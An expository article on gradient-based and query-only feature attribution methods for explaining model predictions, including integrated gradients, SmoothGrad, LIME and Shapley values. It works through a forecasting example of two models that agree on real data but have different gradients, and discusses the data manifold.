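# Gradient-based and black-box explanations of model predictions

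## How gradient explanations and black-box explanations work

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An attribution is a list of scores that measure how much each part of the input contributed to the model's output. These parts, called features, can be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a message or the columns of a bank's customer table. Researchers use attributions because a neural network computes its answer through an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and a person can learn very little about why the network gave that answer by reading through them.

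A model can make correct predictions for a bad reason. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) describes a competition-winning image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark, which appeared on many of the horse photographs. Neither the organisers nor the participants noticed for years. Testing the classifier on more photographs from the same source could not expose the problem, because those photographs carried the watermark too. An attribution with high scores on the watermark could expose it from a single image.

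A gradient explanation uses the derivatives of the model's output with respect to its input, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each feature. With a query-only method, the investigator sends the model altered inputs, or perturbations, and observes the outputs, without using derivatives. Query-only methods are also called "black-box" or "model-agnostic" because they treat the model's internals as hidden.

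### What "mattered" can mean

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined which parts of a photograph of a dog and a ball mattered when a neural network labelled it "pomeranian".

Someone who asks this may want to know about sensitivity, meaning how fast the score for "pomeranian" would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. They may instead want to know each pixel's contribution relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of features, such as an all-black image. The photograph scores higher than the black image, and the task is to divide that difference among the pixels. Or they may want to know what would have happened with another realistic input, such as the same scene with a different breed or the same dog without the ball.

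A feature's sensitivity to small changes can differ from its contribution relative to a baseline. If a dog's face has pushed the score to its ceiling, brightening the face slightly may not change the score, even though the face accounts for almost the whole difference from the score for a black image. Samek and Müller point out that sensitivity analysis, their term for using the gradient to measure importance, technically explains a change in the prediction rather than the prediction itself. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) similarly divides methods into those that measure responses to infinitesimal changes and those that split up the output difference from a baseline. Neither kind covers a realistic alternative to the image, since the classifier wasn't built to classify all-black images.

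### The model and its scores

Write the input as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, where $d$ is the number of features, and the model as a function $f$ that turns $x$ into one number. A classifier has many possible answers, so one has to say which number. The network first computes a raw score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, the logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

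$$P_c(x) = \frac{\exp S_c(x)}{\sum_{k} \exp S_k(x)}$$

Logits of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A pixel that raises every logit equally therefore has a non-zero derivative on the logit scale and a derivative of zero on the probability scale, so an attribution can differ depending on whether $f$ is a logit or a probability.

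In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred logits to probabilities, since a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. Sarpong and Commey (2026) also take $f$ to be the logit in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field. Query-only methods mostly have to use probabilities.

### Gradient explanations

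If a model is linear, $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d + b$, its weights are already an answer to the sensitivity question. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular input it behaves almost as if it were, and the weights of that local linear approximation are the partial derivatives:

$$\text{gradient}_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan and colleagues applied gradient explanations to deep image classifiers. They computed the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel in one backward pass through the network, using the same routine that computes derivatives during training. They took absolute values, kept the largest value across each pixel's three colour channels, and drew the result as a picture. Bright spots mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the class score.

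Multiplying by the feature's own value moves the method from sensitivity towards contribution:

$$\text{gradient} \times \text{input}_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. In a linear model the estimate is exact, because feature $i$ adds $w_i x_i$ to the sum. However, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a pixel with value 0 always gets a score of 0. If black has the value 0, the explanation will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly.

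In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider methods that meet three popular requirements: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline, a feature with no effect on the model gets zero, and the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the scores for each model. They prove that for a smooth model, every such method equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also satisfies a continuity condition, the remainder is at most proportional to the model's curvature. The choice among these methods therefore hardly matters on a nearly linear model, but it can matter more where the curvature is large.

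Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the simplest example of a harmful bend. Let $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. This function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only feature there is and the output would be 0 without it. The usual word for this is saturation. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative over the whole journey from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

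$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average derivative is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the full output. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations along the line approximate the integral.

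Integrated gradients requires a baseline, and the attributions depend on which one is chosen. Sarpong and Commey work through $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients splits the credit evenly, $(1/2, 1/2)$. From the baseline $(1, 0)$, all of it goes to the second feature, $(0, 1)$, because only that feature changes. Both results are correct, but for different comparisons. The straight path from baseline to input is also open to question, since other paths between the same endpoints would preserve the total but could divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight path is the only one that always gives interchangeable features equal credit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples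 to the original uniqueness claims, and proves four replacements.

SmoothGrad addresses a different complaint, that gradient maps of images look like static. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate wildly over tiny distances. They moved from one image to another that a person could not tell apart from it, along a path on which the network classified every image correctly, and the derivatives for a single pixel still changed substantially. So they averaged the gradient over $n$ copies of the input with random noise added:

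$$\text{SmoothGrad}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_j)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They judged by eye that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked best, and the pictures barely changed beyond 50 copies. Sarpong and Commey add that this signed average estimates the exact gradient of a different model, a blurred version of $f$. Averaging absolute values instead, as many do, produces a result that is no longer the gradient of any function.

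Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, which is a limitation. They had no correct answers to compare with, and looked at whether the highlights fell on the object. This tests whether a map is plausible, but not whether it is faithful, meaning how well it matches what the model actually uses. A map can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other.

### Explanations from queries

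Occlusion is the most direct query-only method. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The score for a patch $p$ is the drop it causes:

$$\text{occlusion}_p(x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ greyed out})$$

When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply. If the ball remained visible, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". The experiment showed whether the network was locating the object or guessing from the surroundings.

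In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduce local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME). The method hides many parts of an input, such as an image, at once in random combinations, then uses a regression to estimate each part's effect on the prediction.

1. Divide the image into super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. A list of ones and zeros then describes any altered version: 1 keeps a patch and 0 greys it out.
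2. Draw many such lists $z$ at random, build the corresponding images and query the model on each.
3. Give each altered image a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original, $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$.
4. Fit a linear function from the lists to the model's outputs by weighted least squares, allowing only a small number of patches to have non-zero coefficients. Those coefficients are the attribution.

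For text, the method scores words instead of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. The method gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier would not have stayed this accurate on posts from other sources.

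LIME's weights are a matter of judgement, and the width $\sigma$ is a free choice. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, remove that choice. An example where occlusion fails shows the motivation for them. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$, with input $(1, 1)$ and zero standing for absence. Either feature alone is enough for the full output of 1, so removing just one leaves the output unchanged. Occlusion therefore gives both features a score of zero, even though removing both would reduce the output to 0.

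The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all orders in which one can add the features. Here, whichever comes first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each averages 1/2. In general, with $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

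Twenty features already have more than a million subsets, so nobody computes the sum directly for a large model. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found a shortcut, KernelSHAP, which is LIME's regression with one specific set of weights. A subset that keeps $k$ of the $d$ features gets the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{k}\, k\, (d - k)}$$

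With four features, the weight is 1/4 for subsets of one or three and 1/8 for subsets of two, so nearly empty and nearly full inputs count most. The empty and full inputs have infinite weight, which in practice means that the fitted line must pass through both exactly. The regression coefficients are the Shapley values if the regression covers every subset, but only estimates of them if it uses a random sample. In the two-feature example, an ordinary fit with equal weights on all four subsets also finds slopes of 1/2, but its intercept is 1/4, so it predicts 5/4 for an input whose output is 1. The KernelSHAP constraints remove that error. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) writes KernelSHAP in this form, as one member of a family of local function fits.

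When a feature is "absent", its value still has to be replaced with something. Lundberg and Lee define the replacement as an average over values that fit the known features (a conditional value function). To make this easier to compute, they then assume that features are independent and draw the values without regard to the known features (a marginal value function). This choice matters a lot when features are correlated.

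Shapley values also differ from integrated gradients, and neither is clearly mistaken. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns everything to $x_1$, the feature that limits the output, while Shapley values assign 1/2 to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, call the preference "somewhat subjective".

### A worked comparison

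An example is the function $f(x_1, x_2) = 2\min(x_1, 1) + x_2$, with zero as both the baseline and the value that replaces an occluded feature. Increasing $x_1$ raises the output until $x_1$ reaches 1 and has no effect beyond that. The table gives the scores for $(x_1, x_2)$ at two inputs.

| Method | Input (0.5, 1), output 2 | Input (3, 1), output 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
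| Gradient × input | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

The function is linear from $(0.5, 1)$ down to zero, so all methods that measure contribution agree. The plain gradient is twice as large for $x_1$ as for $x_2$ because it measures change per unit and doesn't account for $x_1$ being only 0.5.

At $(3, 1)$, the function is flat in the first feature, so the gradient for that feature is zero, even though removing the feature reduces the output by two thirds. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value of 3 still gives zero. SmoothGrad would also give zero unless its noise were large enough to bring the feature below 1. The same problem can occur when a function is only nearly flat. Sarpong and Commey use the example of $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, where the output is 0.993 above the baseline but the derivative is only 0.034.

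The gradient of zero correctly measures the output's sensitivity to $x_1$. Suppose that $x_1$ lies between 2 and 4 in all real data. Then no realistic change to $x_1$ would alter the output, and occlusion's score of 2 depends entirely on the model's behaviour at $x_1 = 0$, a value that never occurs. Which number is the better explanation depends on whether anyone cares what the model does at $x_1 = 0$.

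### Levels of access

How much an investigator can compute depends on what the model's owner reveals. With the least access, the investigator sees only the label, such as "pomeranian" or "tennis ball". LIME can still run, since Ribeiro and colleagues allow $f$ to be a plain yes or no, but the investigator can't see the effect of a change to the input unless it flips the label. If the owner reveals probabilities, the investigator can see smaller effects, and occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP work as intended.

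The plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all require access to the model's gradients and use nothing else from inside the model. According to *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a perturbation method needs one input and a pattern of changes, while a gradient method needs one input and enough information about the model to propagate derivatives backwards.

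Some methods use full access to the weights to pass credit back layer by layer, using their own rules instead of the standard gradient. DeepLIFT, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, so it can assign credit even where the gradient is zero. These methods are often closely related to gradient methods. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proved conditions under which four methods from the two groups coincide or approximate one another.

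Gradients differ in kind from weights, though. A gradient depends only on how outputs vary with inputs, so two networks that compute exactly the same function have the same gradients even if their weights differ. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT, by contrast, can give two such networks different attributions. Queries also reveal how outputs vary with inputs, so an investigator without gradient access can in principle estimate gradients by querying the model.

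The two families also differ in how much computation they need. Computing a gradient takes one backward pass. The black-box method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016 used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop, but took around ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network.

### Realistic inputs and the data manifold

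A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers. Choosing those numbers at random virtually always produces static. Images that a camera might produce fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and researchers usually picture that part as a curved surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. At any point on the manifold, tangent directions are those that stay within it to first order, such as turning a dog's head slightly or dimming the light. Normal directions are at right angles to these and lead out of the manifold. An input outside the manifold, or a direction pointing out of it, is called off-manifold.

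Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are readings from two thermometers that always agree. The manifold is the line $x_1 = x_2$, with tangent direction $(1, 1)$ and normal direction $(1, -1)$. Sarpong and Commey point out that occlusion and the marginal form of Shapley values require the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which never occur in such data. Partial derivatives have the same problem on a smaller scale. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ holds $x_2$ fixed, so it follows the direction $(1, 0)$, which is half tangent and half normal.

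Every standard method above leaves the data manifold in some way. Occlusion and LIME insert grey patches, SmoothGrad adds noise, and KernelSHAP combines feature values that do not belong together. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed this problem early in other methods. They wrote that when altered pixels lower a score, the reason may be that the network has never seen anything like the altered image, and they raised a similar concern about the mixed inputs in Shapley calculations. Sarpong and Commey make the same objection to Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, because its straight path from a black image to the input passes through dimmed photographs.

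It is disputed whether a model's response to unrealistic changes explains anything about how it treats real data. Training constrains the output where there are data and leaves it largely free elsewhere, and Sarpong and Commey regard the model's behavior there as extrapolation. They describe an attack in which a model discriminates on real cases but not on the odd inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination. Yet deleting words from newsgroup posts uncovered a real defect, even though the resulting posts were strange. And when two features always move together, only an unrealistic input can separate them and show which one the model relies on.

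Someone who can only query a model has to run it for each answer and never sees its weights or exact derivatives. But they can choose how to change the input. With an image, for example, they can add another dog instead of covering parts of it with grey squares.

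## Two forecasting models that agree on all real data but have different gradients

A July preprint, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), works with two features that always move together, in an example small enough to check by hand. A forecasting model reads two successive measurements of one quantity, $x_1$ and then $x_2$, and predicts the next. In the data, the second measurement is always the same multiple of the first:

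$$x_2 = \delta x_1$$

Two of the preprint's models are

$$f_1(x) = \beta x_2, \qquad f_3(x) = \beta x_2 + \gamma\,(x_2 - \delta x_1)$$

The bracket in $f_3$ equals zero for every real input, so the two models make the same forecast on real data. The preprint does not state its values for $\delta$ and $\gamma$, but the scores it reports fit 0.5 for both. With $\beta = 1$, the models become $f_1 = x_2$ and $f_3 = 1.5x_2 - 0.25x_1$. Both forecast 1 at the real input $(2, 1)$ and 2 at $(4, 2)$. They differ only on inputs that never occur, such as $(2, 2)$, where $f_1$ gives 2 and $f_3$ gives 2.5.

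The gradient of $f_1$ is $(0, 1)$ and the gradient of $f_3$ is $(-0.25, 1.5)$. Someone who reads the gradient of $f_3$ as an explanation will conclude that a higher first measurement, $x_1$, lowers the forecast. But in the real data, $x_2$ and the forecast are both higher whenever $x_1$ is higher.

### The part of the gradient that real data determine

Real inputs lie on a line, and the only realistic change is one that moves $x_2$ by half as much as $x_1$. The tangent direction is therefore $t = (1, 0.5)$, and the normal direction is $(-0.5, 1)$. Projecting a gradient $g$ onto the tangent direction gives its tangent part:

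$$g_{\text{tan}} = \frac{g \cdot t}{t \cdot t}\, t$$

Here $t \cdot t$ is 1.25. For $f_1$, $g \cdot t$ is $0 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and for $f_3$ it is $-0.25 \times 1 + 1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ again. Both tangent parts are then $0.4 \times (1, 0.5)$, and what remains is normal:

$$(0,\ 1) = (0.4,\ 0.2) + (-0.4,\ 0.8)$$
$$(-0.25,\ 1.5) = (0.4,\ 0.2) + (-0.65,\ 1.3)$$

The two models must have the same value of $g \cdot t$, because this product is the rate at which the forecast changes along the line, and two functions with equal values along a line change at equal rates along it. The normal part of the gradient measures how the forecast changes as the input leaves the line, and it depends on $\gamma$, which can take any value. With $\gamma = 100$, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ would be $-50$, and every real forecast would stay the same.

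Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved the general version in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. If the data form a smooth surface of $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$ dimensions, a model's values on the data determine $d$ components of its gradient and leave the other $D - d$ open. For almost any smoothly varying choice of those open components, some smooth function has that gradient and agrees with the original model on all the data.

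In image data, the open components can far outnumber the fixed ones. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, measured how many directions account for 95 per cent of the variance in two standard image collections. They found 153 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, which have 784 pixels each, and 216 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 values each. These counts are only a rough guide to $d$, since the other directions still hold 5 per cent of the variance.

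Anders and colleagues also give a loan example, in which a bank's classifier puts a weight of 0.9 on the applicant's gender and 0.1 on income. Suppose the bank adds a third feature, taxes, which always equal 0.4 times income. It can then add 1,000 times the quantity "0.4 × income − taxes" to the score without changing any decision, because that quantity is always zero. The gradient changes from $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ to $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$, which makes gender look negligible. Projecting either gradient onto the tangent space of the data gives about $(0.9, 0.09, 0.03)$, where gender again has by far the largest weight.

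### What training does with the other directions

Such functions exist, but ordinary training may not find them. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) studies what gradient descent does when the data lie in a flat subspace, starting with linear regression. Its argument applies directly to the forecasting example.

If we train a linear model $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ on the real data by gradient descent, each step adds a multiple of an input to the weights. Every input is a multiple of $(1, 0.5)$, so the weights can move only in the tangent direction, and their normal part keeps its initial value. Training from $(0, 0)$ ends at $(0.4, 0.2)$. Training from $(-0.4, 0.8)$ ends at $(0, 1)$, which is $f_1$, and training from $(-0.65, 1.3)$ ends at $f_3$. All three trained models forecast perfectly on the real data but have different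 gradients.

Melamed and colleagues found the same thing in networks with two layers, trained from standard random starting weights on data in a flat subspace. (They trained only the first layer.) The weights that face the normal directions never receive an update. With high probability, the normal part of the gradient at a real input therefore has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,D}}$$

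where $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active and $\ell = D - d$ is the number of normal directions. If half the neurons are active and 80 per cent of the directions are normal, this comes to about 0.45, however long training lasts. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, reduce it. In the linear example a very light penalty would steer the weights towards $(0.4, 0.2)$, the smallest pair that fits the data.

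The data don't determine the normal part of the gradient, so it depends on the starting weights, the penalties and the design of the network. Some evidence from images supports discarding this part as noise. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) reports visible structure in the tangent part of attributions and none in the rest.

Evidence from language models, however, suggests that derivatives in the normal directions can be useful. In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) examined a tool that averages derivatives over many texts to translate a model's intermediate activations into a ranking of words. They proved that the normal directions can contribute almost anything to this average without changing the model's outputs. They expected the tangent directions to carry most of the useful signal, but in tests on three open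 models, versions restricted to those directions did substantially worse than the original tool. Much of the tool's performance came from the normal directions. They suggest that the normal part still reflects how training shaped the model.

Part of the problem was that the tangent parts of different texts partly cancelled when averaged, which can't happen to the gradient of a single prediction. The tool also works on internal activations rather than inputs. So the result doesn't show that projected attributions are worse, but it is a reason not to assume that the normal part is worthless.

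### The price of projection

Projection gives $f_1$ and $f_3$ the same explanation, as one might want for models that behave identically on real data. But the projected gradient $(0.4, 0.2)$ gives $x_1$ twice the score of $x_2$, even though $x_1$ doesn't appear in $f_1$. Multiplying the scores by the feature values at $(2, 1)$ gives contributions of 0.8 and 0.2, which correctly add up to the forecast of 1 but attribute 80 per cent of it to $x_1$.

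The model $0.5x_1$ also makes the same forecasts on real data. Its gradient is $(0.5, 0)$, and the tangent part is again $(0.4, 0.2)$. Projection therefore cannot distinguish between a model that uses only $x_1$, a model that uses only $x_2$ and a model that gives them weights of opposite sign. Any explanation that depends only on behaviour on real data has the same limitation.

The 80 per cent is also partly an artefact of units, because scaling the features changes which directions are at right angles. Mackey and colleagues point out the same dependence for activations. Doubling the unit of $x_1$ halves its values, so the input $(2, 1)$ becomes $(1, 1)$, the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, and the tangent part of $f_1$'s gradient becomes $(0.5, 0.5)$. The share of $x_1$ drops from 80 per cent to 50. The plain gradient gives $x_1$ a score of zero in either unit.

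The change of units does not affect the rate of change along the line. When $x_1$ rises by one original unit and $x_2$ rises with it, the forecast rises by 0.5. This is a directional derivative, and the preprint recommends derivatives of this kind. But it describes the two measurements together, and the real data don't determine how to divide it between them.

In practice, the tangent directions have to be estimated, because there is no known formula for the surface of realistic photographs. Anders and colleagues estimated them from each image's nearest neighbours where the data were dense enough. The CIFAR-10 data were too sparse for this, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a short code and reconstructs them from it, and derived the tangent directions from that. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

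### Is zero the right score for the first measurement?

The preprint takes the correct score for $x_1$ to be zero under both $f_1$ and $f_3$. For comparison, it adds a model that needs both measurements, $f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1$, on data where random noise makes $x_2$ deviate from $\delta x_1$. The score for $x_1$ should be above zero in this case. The table shows the overall scores that eleven methods gave to $x_1$.

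| Method | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
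| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

All four gradient methods give $x_1$ a non-zero score under $f_3$. KernelSHAP and the three query-only time-series methods below it in the table do too, so avoiding derivatives does not prevent this. KernelSHAP ignores $x_2$ when it replaces the value of $x_1$, so its queries fall off the line. For a linear model, its score for a feature is the feature's weight times the feature's distance from its average. If $x_1$ follows a standard normal distribution, that distance is about 0.8 on average, which gives a score of $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.20$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same product, because both methods measure the same coefficient on a linear model.

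FIT and WinIT replace a feature with values drawn to fit the other measurements, and Dynamask replaces it with a smoothed version of the series. All three give $x_1$ a score of zero under $f_3$, which the preprint counts in their favour. But they also give it a score of zero, or nearly zero, under $f_2$, where $x_1$ matters. When $x_2$ determines $x_1$ exactly, the only replacement for $x_1$ that fits is its original value, so an ideal method that draws replacements to fit the other measurements would give $x_1$ a score of zero under every model, including $0.5x_1$.

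The claim that zero is the correct score for $x_1$ has the same problem. It rests on two criteria: models that agree on all real data must get the same scores, and a feature must get zero if it is conditionally independent of the forecast, meaning that it carries no further information about the forecast once the other inputs are known. $x_1$ gets zero because it adds nothing once $x_2$ is known, but $x_2$ also adds nothing once $x_1$ is known. The preprint nevertheless draws a direct link to the forecast from $x_2$ and none from $x_1$. Applying the second criterion to both features would rule out both links, so the forecast would depend on no input even though it varies with the inputs.

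Two other passages of the preprint conflict with the verdict. Its evaluation protocol includes a check on real data. If an explanation shows no link from an input to the forecast, changing that input while holding the rest fixed should leave the forecast unchanged. Raising $x_1$ by 1 with $x_2$ fixed lowers the forecast of $f_3$ by 0.25, so an explanation that assigns zero to $x_1$ fails the check. According to a remark in the appendix, a non-zero average gradient is sufficient evidence of a link, so there would be one between $x_1$ and the output of $f_3$.

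The example does prove a narrower claim, that gradient scores depend on more than the model's behaviour on real data, because they differ between two models that behave identically on that data. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the explanation should describe the model or the data, which researchers have debated mostly in the context of Shapley values. For an engineer who wants to know what $f_3$ computes, $-0.25$ is the right answer.

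### Tiny steps and noisy measurements

An infinitesimal change to an input barely moves it away from the data, so it may seem unfair to compare computing a gradient with pasting a grey square over a dog's face.

Making the step smaller doesn't help, because a derivative divides the change in output by the step's size but still depends on its direction. If we start at $(2, 1)$ and raise only $x_1$, by 0.01, the new input lies about 0.0045 from the line, and $f_3$ falls by 0.0025. With a step of 0.0001, both numbers are a hundred times smaller, and the ratio of the change in output to the step is still $-0.25$.

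When the data lie on a curved surface, even a tangent step leaves the surface slightly. In *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) use the geometric fact that the distance from the surface after a tangent step shrinks with the square of the step size, whereas after a step with a normal part it shrinks only in proportion to the step size. On a circle of radius 1, a tangent step of 0.01 ends 0.00005 from the circle, and an outward step of 0.01 ends 0.01 from it. As the step size shrinks, the departure from the surface after a tangent step therefore becomes negligible relative to the step.

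The objection is right that a smooth model's output just off the data can't be far from its output on the data. Two smooth models that agree on the data must therefore give similar outputs near it, and only their slopes can differ.

A more important problem is that real measurements are rarely perfect multiples of each other. Let $x_2 = 0.5x_1 + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with standard deviation 1. Every point of the plane is now a possible input, so no direction lies strictly outside the data. The forecasts of $f_1$ and $f_3$ differ by $0.5\sigma\varepsilon$, typically 0.005 when $\sigma$ is 0.01. Because $x_2$ no longer determines $x_1$ exactly, $f_3$ now has a direct link from $x_1$ by the preprint's criterion, and the gradient methods were right to give $x_1$ a non-zero score. This holds for any $\sigma$ above zero, even one millionth, but the correct score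 is zero when $\sigma$ is exactly zero, although nobody could tell the two data sets apart. This makes the criterion hard to apply to real data.

In training, the change is gradual. He et al. show that with any noise at all, linear regression has a single best solution, which also fixes the normal weights. But unless the target is exactly linear, keeping the error in those weights small takes a number of examples that grows as $1/\sigma^2$. Up to a constant factor, that means roughly 10,000 examples when $\sigma$ is 0.01 and a million when it is 0.001. In their analysis of linear networks, training time grows at the same rate, and in their experiments, ReLU networks needed much more data than linear ones. In practice, then, almost flat data behave much like exactly flat data, so it is useful to ask how much the data vary along a direction, given how much data and training the model had.

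### Directions, noisy copies and paths

Gradient methods can leave the data in three separate ways, and a repair for one may do nothing for the others.

The plain gradient is computed at a real input, so it can only go wrong through the direction of its steps. SmoothGrad also uses noisy copies of the input that are themselves off the data. If MNIST digits occupied a flat surface of 153 dimensions, about 80 per cent of the squared length of the added noise would be perpendicular to that surface. The noise doesn't affect the gradient of $f_3$, which is the same everywhere, so SmoothGrad and the plain gradient have identical scores in the table.

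Integrated gradients has the path to worry about as well. In the forecasting example, though, the path is faultless. The straight line from the baseline $(0, 0)$ to the input $(2, 1)$ consists entirely of realistic inputs. Under $f_1$ the scores are 0 and 1, and under $f_3$ they are $-0.5$ and 1.5. The general formula for a path $\gamma(\alpha)$ from baseline to input shows why:

$$\text{score}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\, \frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

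The integrands for all features sum to the rate of change of $f$ along the path. If the path stays within the data, that rate depends only on the tangent part of the gradient, so the scores sum to 1 for both models. Each separate score uses a partial derivative, which includes the normal part, so the models' behaviour on real data does not determine how that total is split among the features.

Most data are curved, so the straight line that integrated gradients follows leaves them. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, trained a small network to separate two interlocking half-moons of points. The network's output was nearly flat except at the boundary between the moons, where it was very steep, so they expected points deep inside one moon to get similar scores. Integrated gradients gave some of these points very different scores, because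 the straight line from the baseline to them ran mostly through the steep region. Along such a line, one coordinate could get a large positive score and the other a large negative one. The scores still added up to the correct total, so checking for completeness would not reveal the problem.

Their fix, Geodesic Integrated Gradients, replaces the straight line with a path that avoids steep regions as far as possible. On the half-moons it gave consistently high scores to points far from the boundary. Salek and Enguehard also state a theorem that scores along such a path never cancel, so that their absolute values add up to the size of the change in output. The forecasting model $f_3$ is a counterexample. Its partial derivatives are constant, so every path from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$ gives scores of $-0.5$ and 1.5, whose absolute values add up to 2 while the output changes by 1. A better path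 can remove cancellation caused by the original path, but not cancellation caused by the model, as in $f_3$.

Avoiding steep regions is also a different aim from staying realistic. Kim and colleagues try to do both for images. They build on Guided Integrated Gradients, an earlier method that changes the pixels with the smallest derivatives first. Because it changes some pixels and leaves their neighbours alone, it passes through images that no camera would produce. The new method makes the same kind of choice within the code of an autoencoder:

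1. Encode the baseline and the input as two short lists of numbers.
2. Starting from the baseline's code, decode the current code into an image and calculate how the classifier's output responds to each number in the code.
3. Pick the small fraction of numbers with the weakest effect and move them towards their values in the input's code.
4. Repeat until the code reaches that of the input.
5. Decode every code along the way, multiply each pixel's partial derivative by the change in that pixel from one image to the next, and add up the products.

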